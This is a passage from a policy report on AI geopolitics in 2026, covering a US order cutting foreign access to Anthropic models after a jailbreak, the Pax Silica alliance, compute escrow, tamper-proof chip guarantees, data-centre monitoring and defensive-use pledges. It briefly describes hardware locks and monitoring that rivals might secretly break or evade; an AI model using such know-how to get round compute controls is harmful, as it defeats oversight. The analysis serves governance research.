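S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order had undergone no interagency review and that none was required. Commerce therefore did not have to consult the State Department about the order's effect on alliances, even though State was about to host a summit on sharing AI with partners.

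The order also hurt American customers, which probably helped the partners. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News (2026), and an American customer with employees in Canada sued. If Anthropic could have separated foreigners from Americans, the order would have harmed Americans much less, and Lutnick would have had less reason to lift it quickly.

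### Did partners lose confidence?

America's partners still joined its other AI projects after the order, which suggests that it had not badly shaken them. On 25 June, while both models were still off, the European Commission signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply chains behind AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, ten countries also signed that day. Britain, which had been refused an exemption in June, signed another American AI declaration in November.

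Signatures are poor evidence of trust, however. Under the threshold formula for partners, if an independent programme would cost a state half of what it would lose by being abandoned, the state stays with its protector as long as its confidence is at least 50 per cent, so its confidence could fall from 90 to 60 per cent without changing its decision. Few governments could have built a substitute for Mythos 5 at a price they would accept, so most would have stayed in the American camp whether or not they were angry.

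Spending would be stronger evidence. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty" and notes that the Commission had recently adopted a package of measures for that purpose, including a new law on chips. Such a package takes months to prepare, so the June order can't have caused it. The order may still have made the package easier to defend, and Stan thought the order strengthened the case for sovereign alternatives.

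A switch to Chinese suppliers would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect their low prices rather than a loss of trust in Washington. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, observes that cheap Chinese open-weight models have been taking customers from American companies. The clearest sign of lost trust would be a government paying extra for a second supplier, or requiring its critical systems to work on a model hosted in its own country.

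Private customers had their own reasons to do this. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) argued that if such blocks became frequent, British companies that build products on American models would always be a step behind. Allies had another reason to expect more blocks after 26 June, when OpenAI, at the government's request, released its next models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

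Restored access can also be less useful than it seems. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error, and made this margin much larger than for any earlier model. The blocked requests include searches for security flaws, which defenders need to find before attackers do. Anthropic admits that the filter it added to satisfy the government stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A partner with access only to Fable 5 may therefore have to defend its networks with Opus 4.8, while organisations on the US government's approved list use Mythos 5.

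### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

The June order left partners fearing abandonment. Washington's main programme for sharing AI with them carries more risk of entrapment.

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, signing the Pax Silica Declaration with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

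The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to very little, saying they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. Britain had signed it six months before the White House refused Britain's request. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports complaints that the group is non-binding, centres on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico, though he still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind.

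In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, condemned the way economic coercion left America's friends "forced to choose between their sovereignty and their prosperity" (ANI, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). Six months later his own department was drafting a letter that would make them choose between the United States and China. In the draft, which Reuters obtained and Stanciuc describes, the drafters wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and told the 35 countries that had signed the statement on AI access that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese AI groupings.

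Xi launched the Chinese grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026. Only Kazakhstan, an important source of critical minerals, had joined both it and Pax Silica. Pax Silica members get access to shared investment opportunities, which they would lose if they also joined the Chinese grouping.

Washington has a serious security argument for wanting exclusive partnerships. An unnamed official told reporters it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative China had designed to promote a competing one. A partner with close ties to both sides could leak American technology, deliberately or through carelessness. The more powerful the technology, the fewer leaks Washington can tolerate, so it might share model weights only with partners that had cut their ties with China.

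However, a partner would have to make its concession first. A country that gives up its Chinese options becomes less likely to leave, so by Zagare and Kilgour's logic Washington can then be less dependable with less risk of losing it. Under the draft letter, the partner would make a firm commitment in return for Washington's promise to try.

China can also offer partners models with downloadable weights, which most American companies don't, and Beijing can't recall a model once a partner has downloaded it. In Anthropic's own tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7 had none of Mythos 5's special abilities, but a partner that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have used it for that routine work. A partner that had ruled out Chinese AI would have had to rely on whichever American models Washington left available.

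### The San Francisco Declaration and Beijing's objection

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to protect sensitive technology, including software, materials, components and know-how, that would give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage. They also agreed to protect critical infrastructure such as ports, communications networks, energy systems and digital platforms. The declaration also commits them to set up five working groups and coordinate against economic coercion.

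The breadth follows from how AI gets made. Helberg pointed out that the technology for designing a chip, the machines that make it and the port that ships it may each be in a different country. Anyone trying to steal the technology or blockade the supply needs to target only the weakest of these countries.

Some partners welcome the cooperation. Erez Askal, head of Israel's national AI directorate, said that true technological sovereignty comes from deep alliances and "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). Israel has more leverage than most partners because it sells defence and cyber technology that the others want.

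A partner with less to sell has more reason for caution. If China retaliated against American chip controls by restricting mineral exports to one signatory, the others' promise to coordinate a response would apply even to those that had opposed the controls. This would be entrapment in an economic conflict rather than a war. The promise is loose enough that a reluctant government could do very little, which would disappoint a government that needed help.

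Beijing publicly objects to exclusion. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded the next day that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles around it, as 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026) reported. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" and predicted that they too would face higher costs and slower innovation.

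A Chinese planner could have a real security worry, even though China also has a commercial interest in selling to these countries and its talk of openness fits poorly with its control over rare earths. The declaration's signatories want to depend less on China, which would make it easier for them to join American sanctions in a crisis. They also want to deny China technology it needs to keep up. Both increase the chance that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, and the signatories offered China nothing that would limit how the United States might use it.

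Beijing has separate reasons to fear what America's partners withhold from it and what they might do to it. Washington could address the fear of what partners might do, without reopening its supply chains to China, by stating which capabilities it will not give them, such as tools for attacking power grids. Partners would lose little of their defence, but the statement would not address Beijing's concern about what they withhold.

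### Terms that would make supply dependable

A company can't promise access that its government may forbid, so any useful guarantee has to bind the government as well. The June case suggests several terms for such a guarantee, each of which would reduce security somewhat.

Advance notice of a shutoff gives partners time to switch models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a partner's cyber-defence agency needs 20 days to test another model and move its work there. With no notice, it would have had no working system for the whole of the June shutoff, about 19 days. With 14 days' notice, it would have been without one for six days. The dispute might have ended before the shutoff began, since Lutnick started easing the order 14 days after he issued it.

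But if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as the government feared, two weeks' notice would have given attackers that long to use it. As a compromise, the government could promise notice before cutting off access for policy reasons, but keep the right to suspend it immediately in an emergency. An emergency suspension would last a fixed number of days, after which the government would have to lift it or give its partners written reasons. Officials could still call a policy decision an emergency, but they would have to defend that claim within days.

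Notice also helps only customers who know where they use a model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for hidden connections, such as coding tools and sales platforms that automatically adopt a developer's newest model. A partner could add a right to keep using the previous model whenever the government suspends a new one. This would weaken security very little, because the older model is already in wide use, and Anthropic's customers had that access anyway in June.

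Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, which avoided having to check each user's nationality. A leader could agree on a similar list with each partner before a crisis, starting with the partner's cyber-defence agency and the operators of its power grid and banks.

Every organisation on the list adds staff whom a rival could bribe and accounts it could steal, so the leader would want to be able to remove a compromised organisation at once. That doesn't require Lutnick's freedom to change the whole list at any time, and a partner could reasonably ask for consultation, at least with the State Department, before the leader removes all of a country's organisations. Countries without an exemption might end up worse off, because once developers can tell approved foreigners from the rest, cutting off the rest no longer disrupts American business and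 fewer Americans will complain.

A partner that ran its own copy of a model in its own data centre could have kept using it after 12 June, because no official in Washington could have switched it off. Its requests would also stay private, whereas Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. The partner might still have broken American law, since the order also covered transfers within a single foreign country. One ministry could have needed a licence to pass the model to another.

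The security risk is far higher than for the other terms, because nobody can recall stolen weights. The partner, or a thief, could strip out the safeguards. Anthropic fixed the June jailbreak by adding a filter to its own service, but if others held local copies, it would have to persuade every holder to install the fix. A local copy would also become outdated within months unless the leader kept sending new ones, and supplying them would give the leader back some of its control.

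A rival would object most to local custody. If Japan or Taiwan held a copy of a model like Mythos 5, Beijing would have to plan for a neighbour that could find and exploit flaws in Chinese networks without American permission, and Washington would risk being blamed for what its partner did. A leader could reduce both risks by handing over an older model, or one trained only to find and repair flaws in the partner's own software. Such a model wouldn't match the best attackers, but the partner could use it until access to the newest models returned.

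## Placing compute under outside control as a guarantee

A leader can use compute to reassure a rival as well as assure a partner. The simplest way is compute escrow, the reducible cost mentioned earlier, in which another party holds some of the leader's chips as a pledge of good behaviour.

### How compute escrow would work

Under a proposal by Patell and Guest, the United States would house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control. American companies and agencies would still use the chips remotely to train and run models, but the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rival. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and offer the idea for a future in which the risk of preventive war looks much greater. They identify three difficulties with the proposal.

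One question is when the host should return the assets. If it returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait for that date and then attack. Chips suit escrow better than money in this respect. A leader that can still use its chips while they are abroad has less need to get them back, so they can stay there indefinitely. Alternatively, the host could return the assets some years after the leader's AI reached an agreed level, which would give the rival time to negotiate or catch up in relative safety.

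But chips lose value quickly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an estimate that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. A leader that never replaced its pledged chips would soon have little to lose, so the agreement would have to require it to keep them current.

It is also hard to decide how much to pledge. In the model of restraint described earlier, a penalty works only if it at least equals V_D, what an aggressive leader would gain by exploiting its advantage. With escrow, the leader also has to consider whether the host would really act. If it puts that chance at h, and the chips are worth m, the pledge restrains it only when

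h × m ≥ V_D, which is the same as m ≥ V_D / h.

Suppose V_D is 10. If the host is certain to act, the leader needs to pledge chips worth 10. If the host has a one in two chance of acting, the pledge must be worth 20, and if the chance is one in ten, it must be worth 100. Because AI could make the leader far richer, Patell and Guest suggest increasing the pledge as the leader's economy grows, or pledging things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Losing most of its compute might also leave the leader unable to run the AI it needed to dominate anyone, but only if domination took longer than the host's response.

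The last difficulty is that a leader strong enough to overpower its rival could probably overpower the host too, and take back its chips. Patell and Guest partly answer this by suggesting that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. The leader could still copy its models home beforehand, and would then lose only the hardware.

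### Who should hold the chips

| Host | Would it act against the leader? | Risk of wrongful seizure | Effect on the leader's partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral state | Perhaps, if the leader could not frighten or bribe it | Low | Little |
| Partner | Doubtful while it depends on the leader | Moderate, in a quarrel over protection or supply | The host gains leverage but may become a target |
| Rival | Very likely | High | They may fear that the rival will steal the models or blackmail the leader |

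A rival that held the chips would not have to trust anyone else to act. But it could seize them in an unrelated dispute, and it would have years to try to steal the models running on them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology can already protect models against the most capable state attackers. But a government that controls the land, power supply and police around a data centre is particularly hard to keep out. Washington also works hard to keep advanced chips away from China, so it is very unlikely to put them there voluntarily.

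A neutral state has no obvious reason to seize the chips without cause, and little reason to make an enemy of a country that has just shown it can defeat a great power.

A partner that held the chips would gain some leverage against abandonment. If Japan held a quarter of America's AI chips, it could threaten to switch them off if the United States cut off its access to models, as it did to every foreign customer in June 2026. An ordinary American data centre on Japanese territory gives Japan less leverage, because far less is at stake. But once Japan had seized the chips over its own grievance, China would have lost its guarantee. If the United States expected such quarrels, it would pledge fewer chips. Japan might also become a target, since an enemy planning to attack the United States would have a reason to hit those data centres first.

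Beijing would have to believe that Japan would destroy American property within hours of an American attack on China, when Chinese retaliation made American protection most valuable to Japan. That is very hard to believe, so h in the formula above would be close to zero, and no realistic number of chips could make up for it.

A partner could house the chips without having to make that decision. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, which would stop it from running without regular approval, possibly from several independent parties. If Beijing's approval were required, Beijing would not need to trust Tokyo. But Beijing could then also switch the chips off during a crisis over Taiwan, so partners would not want to run their own defences on them.

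### Hardware that enforces a promise

A more ambitious proposal would build the guarantee into the hardware itself, wherever it is located. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this flexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a simpler chip, the guarantee processor, and all data going in or out would pass through that processor. A leader might, for example, have promised not to use more than 100 units of computation to train any model.

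1. Each guarantee processor counts the work its AI chip does on a training run and signs the count with a secret key.
2. The processors exchange their counts over encrypted links and add them up.
3. They issue a signed statement that the total is below 100. The rival can check the signature, but learns neither the exact total nor anything else about the model.
4. If the leader has agreed to enforcement as well as checking, the processors block further training when the total reaches 100.

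If anyone broke into the enclosure, it would erase the key, so the device could no longer sign anything. It could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne explain that claims about past use require only that tampering leave traces. A guarantee about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip before the owner can get around the rules. A promise of restraint concerns future use, so it needs this stronger protection.

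Whoever approves changes to the rules ultimately controls the chip. This could be the chip's owner alone or a group of states that must all sign. The processors might require a signed update, for example every three months, and stop the chip if none arrived.

The same hardware could assure a partner. A leader could install a model on secure devices in the partner's country, where the partner could use it privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. If the leader had no way to withdraw the model, the partner would have most of the benefits of a local copy with much less risk of theft. Updates are the weak point, because if Washington alone signed them, it could shut the devices down within months by refusing to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that chips could permanently allow certain approved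 work, such as running a model that the authorities have found to be safe, and a partner should ask for this guarantee.

No such device could detect what people did with the results. A search for flaws in a network runs the same way on the hardware whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

### The two sovereignty guarantees

Aarne and Petrie propose using flexHEG to support a promise that a state's AI will not threaten other states' sovereignty, even if the balance of power shifts. In the narrow version, a leader promises not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. In the broad version, the leader promises not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that would threaten others, which extends the protection to states without nuclear weapons.

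| The leader promises | Nuclear-armed rival | Partner under the leader's nuclear umbrella | Partner with no nuclear protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to undermine nuclear deterrents | Protected | Protected only if the rival promises the same | Not protected |
| Not to deploy threatening non-nuclear weapons | Gains a further layer of protection | Protected from the leader, but extended deterrence may weaken | Protected from the leader, but may lose help against the rival |

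Aarne and Petrie say the narrow guarantee would protect states under another state's nuclear umbrella, among others. However, Japan relies on American nuclear weapons, and an American promise to leave China's deterrent alone does nothing to preserve America's own. Japan would benefit if China promised to leave the American deterrent alone. The United States would still be exposed to Chinese retaliation, so the old doubt about whether it would risk its own cities to defend an ally's would remain.

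The broad guarantee would be valuable to a partner that fears its protector, as Denmark had reason to after the American threats over Greenland. But if the leader gave up weapons it would have used on a partner's behalf, that partner would want to know what would replace them.

Neither guarantee would be easy to check. States could use an ordinary treaty to ban known threats to nuclear deterrents, such as highly advanced missile defence. But to rule out technologies nobody has thought of yet, the rival would have to monitor the leader's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think this might become possible if AI running on secure hardware did most of the research, though it would be very intrusive. For the broad guarantee, they suggest AI-controlled weapons that verifiably refuse to take part in an attack, but they rank this among their most speculative ideas.

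A rival may also refuse to settle for either one, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, it might be too far behind to insist on anything. Aarne and Petrie expect weaker states to push for limits on the leader's advantage itself while they still have leverage. These could include caps on computing power, shared access to the best models, or a mutual veto that lets each bloc disable much of the other's compute.

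Aarne and Petrie suggest, based on their model, that such an agreement could hold if racing carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and the first to cheat had no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning. Their result also assumes that both sides value victory only moderately more than the existing balance. Suppose, as a simplification, that keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning 1.5, and losing or catastrophe 0. At those thresholds, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, roughly the same as keeping the agreement. If winning is worth 3, cheating is worth about 2, twice as much as keeping the agreement.

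Locked hardware can make cheating more dangerous. If one state secretly learned to break the locks, its rivals' chips would still be held to the agreed limits while it moved ahead. Under an agreement that only checked compliance, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the cheating.

### What exists in late 2026

Only some of the components exist. VentureBeat describes Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, as the first system to encrypt data across a whole rack, including 72 AI chips. Nvidia designed this for commercial security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that secure hardware on AI chips still needs research before governments could rely on it for regulation or treaties. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that full chip-level governance is not yet available for most hardware.

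Petrie and Aarne estimated that built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started serious work on it. If that work started in January 2027, the displacement would happen in late 2030 at the earliest and possibly not until late 2034.

The Chip Security Act, which American lawmakers are considering, is much simpler. It would require a way of checking whether exported AI chips had been diverted to places such as China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that in mid-November the bill was still a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him that chip tracking was feasible, while the industry's trade group had called the requirements "potentially infeasible".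 Periodic inspections could satisfy the committee's text, which Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises for not requiring surprise visits. The law would apply only to chips that the United States sends abroad, so it would give Beijing no information about what American laboratories do at home.

Adding monitoring equipment to existing data centres may be quicker. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that rivals will trust each other's chips at all. His working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposes simple devices that record the traffic between a data centre's machines. The leader would keep the records. The rival would receive only short codes computed from them, which would expose any later alteration. It could also demand random samples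 for checking in a sealed facility.

Cankaya wants monitoring to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* puts the cost of the equipment needed to stop hidden leaks below 1 per cent, though that figure came from a three-week research sprint. Such monitoring could show that the leader had kept its promise so far, but it would not prevent the leader from breaking it later. It would also miss secret data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a related proposal for recording traffic, explicitly leaves that problem aside.

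### Assets that lock themselves

Patell and Guest also consider doing without a host. Under automatic degradation, evidence of an American first strike would trigger the locking or gradual disabling of important American assets, for instance by cutting power to military data centres. Their closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any party to it could report serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

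The obvious danger is a false trigger. To use invented numbers, if each year brought a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real American first strike and the same chance of a false alarm, about half the leaders the system punished would be innocent, even if it caught every real attack. A rival could also deliberately cause a false alarm just before launching its own attack. Patell and Guest think that forging an authenticated message might be harder than jamming one, but that fooling physical sensors, such as radar or seismic detectors, could be easier than hiding an attack from the sensors.

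A false trigger would harm partners too if the locked data centres were helping to defend them. A temporary or gradual lock would leave time to correct a mistake, and the parties could exempt purely defensive systems. A human override would also help, but an aggressive leader might use it to escape punishment. The leader could also build new systems without the lock, although duplicating everything would be expensive.

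### A joint project that rivals could monitor

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies pool money, chips and expertise to train the most advanced models together. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and get limited access while the United States keeps the lead. The United States would probably make the final decisions after consulting its partners, and the computing clusters would be in the United States under American security.

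Partners would get access to the models, remotely or through licensed organisations that held the weights in their own countries. They would also have some leverage, because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. Belfield thinks partners could threaten to build a rival project without the United States, but admits that this would be a poor second best, particularly for East Asian allies that depend on American forces. Britain and Canada helped the United States build the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, but Washington denied them access to it after the Second World War. Partners would therefore want their rights in writing before they contributed anything.

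Belfield would exclude China because he considers the risk of espionage too high. China could still receive edited safety test results, learn when training runs took place and how much compute they used, and perhaps inspect some sites. He argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since an American president would find it hard to bring allies and companies into a secret plan.

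That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the president would not need the allies' agreement to use a finished model running in the United States. The allies could withhold machines and chips for the next model, but that would be too late if the current one already gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The project would also be designed to give the United States and its allies a clear lead, and Belfield accepts that China might feel threatened by it. Monitoring could show China how quickly that lead was growing, which might calm its planners or convince them that they had little time left.

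Putting some of the clusters in allied countries would let the allies switch those clusters off. Belfield prefers to keep the clusters together because scattered sites would cost more, be harder to protect, and make it harder to show a rival that no secret training run was under way.

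## Pledging to use AI only for defence

A leader that keeps all its chips and models at home can still promise to use them only for defence. Officials and researchers use "only for defence" to describe at least four different promises, and a leader could keep one while doing what another forbids.

### What each pledge forbids

| Pledge | Example of a breach | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| No first strike with AI-derived weapons | Disabling a rival's missiles and command centres before it has attacked anyone | The rival would see the damage, but might not know who caused it or whether AI played a part |
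| No AI-enabled attack on nuclear forces | Planting disruptive code in a rival's nuclear command network | The rival, if it found the code |
| Human control of military decisions | Letting software launch an attack that no person approved | Almost nobody outside the leader's armed forces |
| Powerful cyber models for defenders only | Giving such a model to a unit that breaks into foreign networks | The model's developer, if it runs the model itself |

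Patell and Guest propose two forms of the first pledge. The Pentagon could affirm that it would use AI-derived weapons from its secret programmes only to respond to aggression. Alternatively, the government could adopt a no-first-strike policy, for instance in the armed forces' standing rules of engagement. This would forbid much less, because Patell and Guest define a first strike as an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A surprise raid on a single chip factory would be neither a first strike nor a response to aggression, so a no-first-strike policy would not reassure a rival that feared such raids.

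"AI-derived" is also hard to define. If engineers used a model to design one part of an otherwise ordinary missile, the rival could not tell from the damage it caused. In time, almost every new weapon may be AI-derived in this sense. It would be easier to judge whether the leader had kept a pledge that banned certain attacks, however the weapons were designed. But such a pledge would restrict the leader's whole arsenal, which would worry partners more.

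A pledge not to attack nuclear forces would have to distinguish attacking from spying. Code that copies messages from a command network can often disrupt the network too, so a rival that found such code could not be sure what the leader intended. AI might also help the leader locate submarines or mobile missile launchers. This would help prepare an attack but would not itself be one, and the rival would probably never notice.

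Governments may still be open to this pledge, even though New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI's role in nuclear matters than on other AI or nuclear questions. However, the pledge would leave partners somewhat less assured. An American threat to use nuclear weapons to defend Japan is more believable if the United States could first destroy many of the missiles that might hit it in return, and this pledge would rule out using AI to do so.

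A promise of human control is about how the leader makes decisions, so it doesn't rule out any particular attack. A president could personally order a first strike without breaking that promise.

A pledge to restrict cyber models to defenders limits who can use them. Anthropic already does something similar by giving Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work. But a user may still misuse the model's work after it has finished, by exploiting a flaw instead of repairing it. The developer can at least look for suspicious requests. A rival has to trust the developer, and even an honest developer may not know what its government is doing with other models. The pledge therefore helps the partners given access much more than it reassures a rival.

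### The argument over nuclear no first use

The closest precedent is the long American debate about no first use, a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless someone else has used them first. *No First Use of Nuclear Weapons Is Still a Bridge Too Far* (Einhorn, 2021) describes a version in which the United States would use them only in response to a nuclear attack on itself or its allies and partners. Under a related policy, "sole purpose", the United States would declare that its nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attacks and, if necessary, retaliate for them. *The US “Sole Purpose” Debate* (Arndt, Horovitz and Wachs, 2021) treats the debate over this policy as the latest round of an old dispute about how far to reduce the role of nuclear weapons.

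President Obama stopped short of a sole-purpose declaration in 2010 because he judged that America's non-nuclear forces could not yet do enough on their own. He considered no first use in 2016. According to Physics Today's *US officials express opposition to Obama's "no first use" nuclear proposal* (2016), the secretaries of state, defence and energy all opposed it, and officials warned that Britain, France, Japan and South Korea might feel the need to develop their own nuclear programmes. Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, so the warning really concerned Japan and South Korea.

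All four governments objected in private, as Josh Rogin reported in a column reprinted by Jewish World Review. The Heritage Foundation, which opposes no first use, quotes former White House official Jon Wolfsthal about a call from the office of Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe. Wolfsthal said the objection had "almost everything to do with China". By September Obama seemed likely to drop the idea. According to a New York Times report excerpted in Carnegie Endowment's *Obama Unlikely to Vow No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2016), his advisers had argued that no first use could undermine allies and embolden Russia and China.

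Joe Biden had supported a sole-purpose declaration as a candidate, and his administration reviewed the question in 2021. Sevastopulo's *Allies lobby Biden to prevent shift to 'no first use'* (2021) reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia lobbied against a change. DW's *US allies fret Biden may change nuclear policy* (2021) adds that some allies expected Biden to avoid no first use but worried he would choose sole purpose instead.

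The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review rejected both formulas as unacceptably risky because competitors were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage to the United States and its allies, some of whom were especially vulnerable. It kept sole purpose as a long-term goal.

A no-first-use pledge could have covered partners against nuclear attack, but they objected because they also feared attacks with other weapons. The Lowy Institute's *No first use doctrine would undermine American nuclear deterrence* calls such a pledge "cold comfort" for Japan, Taiwan and Australia, since America's most powerful weapons would protect them only after a nuclear attack.

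Supporters of no first use reply that the threat they want to give up is barely believable, because an American first use of nuclear weapons against China or Russia would invite nuclear retaliation. They argue that an ally facing a conventional invasion should therefore put more trust in conventional forces. They add that a rival that fears an American first strike may fire early in a crisis, which would harm allies too. The Japan Times (2021) proposed answering allied objections by involving allies more deeply in American planning and operations, so that they could help fill any gap the pledge left.

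An unlikely threat can still deter, as Healey's 5 per cent implies, so giving it up weakens deterrence somewhat. The pledge's supporters are probably right that this threat was already weak, but telling an anxious ally that one of its guarantees was never strong will not make it feel safer. Brookings' *Before moving to no first use, think about Northeast Asia* accepted the case for deeper consultation with Japan and South Korea but opposed the pledge, mainly because of North Korea.

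A promise to use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression would weaken partners' protection less than a nuclear no-first-use pledge would. If China attacked Japan with conventional missiles, the United States could still respond with AI-derived weapons, because a conventional attack is aggression. Partners would lose that protection, as they would under nuclear no first use, only if the leader promised to use AI weapons solely against a state that had used them first. A drafter who copies the words "no first use" into an AI commitment could make that narrower promise by accident.

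### Whether rivals and allied publics believe such pledges

On 10 June 1982, NATO leaders declared in Bonn that they would never use any of their weapons except in response to attack. Five days later, the Soviet Union promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia withdrew the Soviet promise in 1993, when its conventional forces were much weaker and it had more reason to rely on nuclear ones.

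NATO repeated in 1991 that none of its weapons would "ever be used except in self-defence". In 1999 it bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo, although Yugoslavia had not attacked any NATO member. Western governments defended the campaign as a way to stop atrocities, and many people accept that. But a planner in Beijing or Moscow can cite it as a case in which an alliance made a broad defensive-use pledge and set it aside once no rival could stop it. Chinese officials have particular cause to remember the campaign, because American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, which Washington called a mistake.

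In a 2024 article in International Security, Caitlin Talmadge, Lisa Michelini and Vipin Narang examined how adversaries judged the Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges. They concluded that adversaries believed a pledge only when relations were already fairly good, or when the state making it had no forces able to strike first. Neither condition would hold for the United States and China if the United States had a large lead in AI.

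China has promised no first use since its first nuclear test in 1964, and in 2024 it proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers negotiate a treaty on it. This suggests that Beijing sees some value in such pledges, although the treaty would have required little of China beyond what it had already promised. Many American analysts doubt that China would keep its pledge if it were losing a war, particularly now that its arsenal is growing.

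Experimental evidence is a little more encouraging. Besides Takei's survey, mentioned earlier, Patell and Guest cite Cebul and colleagues, who found that reassurances are more credible from a state with a reputation for restraint. This helps a leader only if its record is good, and the power-shift problem limits how much even a good record can prove.

The evidence on partners comes mostly from governments, and their publics may see things differently. Many Western Europeans in the early 1980s were more frightened of the new American missiles than of doing without them. South Koreans lean the other way, with 71 per cent wanting their country to have its own nuclear weapons in a poll that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published in February 2022. Biden's review was not yet public, and the United States had made no pledge of no first use. If a similar poll found 71 per cent after a leader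 made a defensive-use pledge, the pledge would not explain the result. To measure the pledge's effect, pollsters would need to ask the same question before and after it, or put the pledge to only half of the respondents.

A pledge to use AI only for defence can fail with rivals and partners at the same time. A rival that judges the leader by its capabilities may dismiss the pledge, while a partner unsure what the leader is willing to do may take it as a sign of weakening support. Some critics say that a no-first-use pledge would not be believed and would also embolden rivals. This argument is harder to follow, because a rival must at least partly believe the pledge to be emboldened by it.

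### The exception for partners

A leader that pledges to use its AI weapons only if its own territory is attacked leaves its partners exposed. If the pledge also lets it defend partners, its rival has to worry about when the leader will decide that a partner needs defending.

The American strikes on Iran show why this worry is reasonable. Israel started that round of fighting by attacking Iran on 13 June 2025, saying it was acting against a growing nuclear threat. Nine days later, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Washington justified this partly as the defence of another nation, which is the loophole that Patell and Guest warn about. Iran had good reason to conclude that an American promise to fight only in defence would not protect it if one of America's partners attacked it first.

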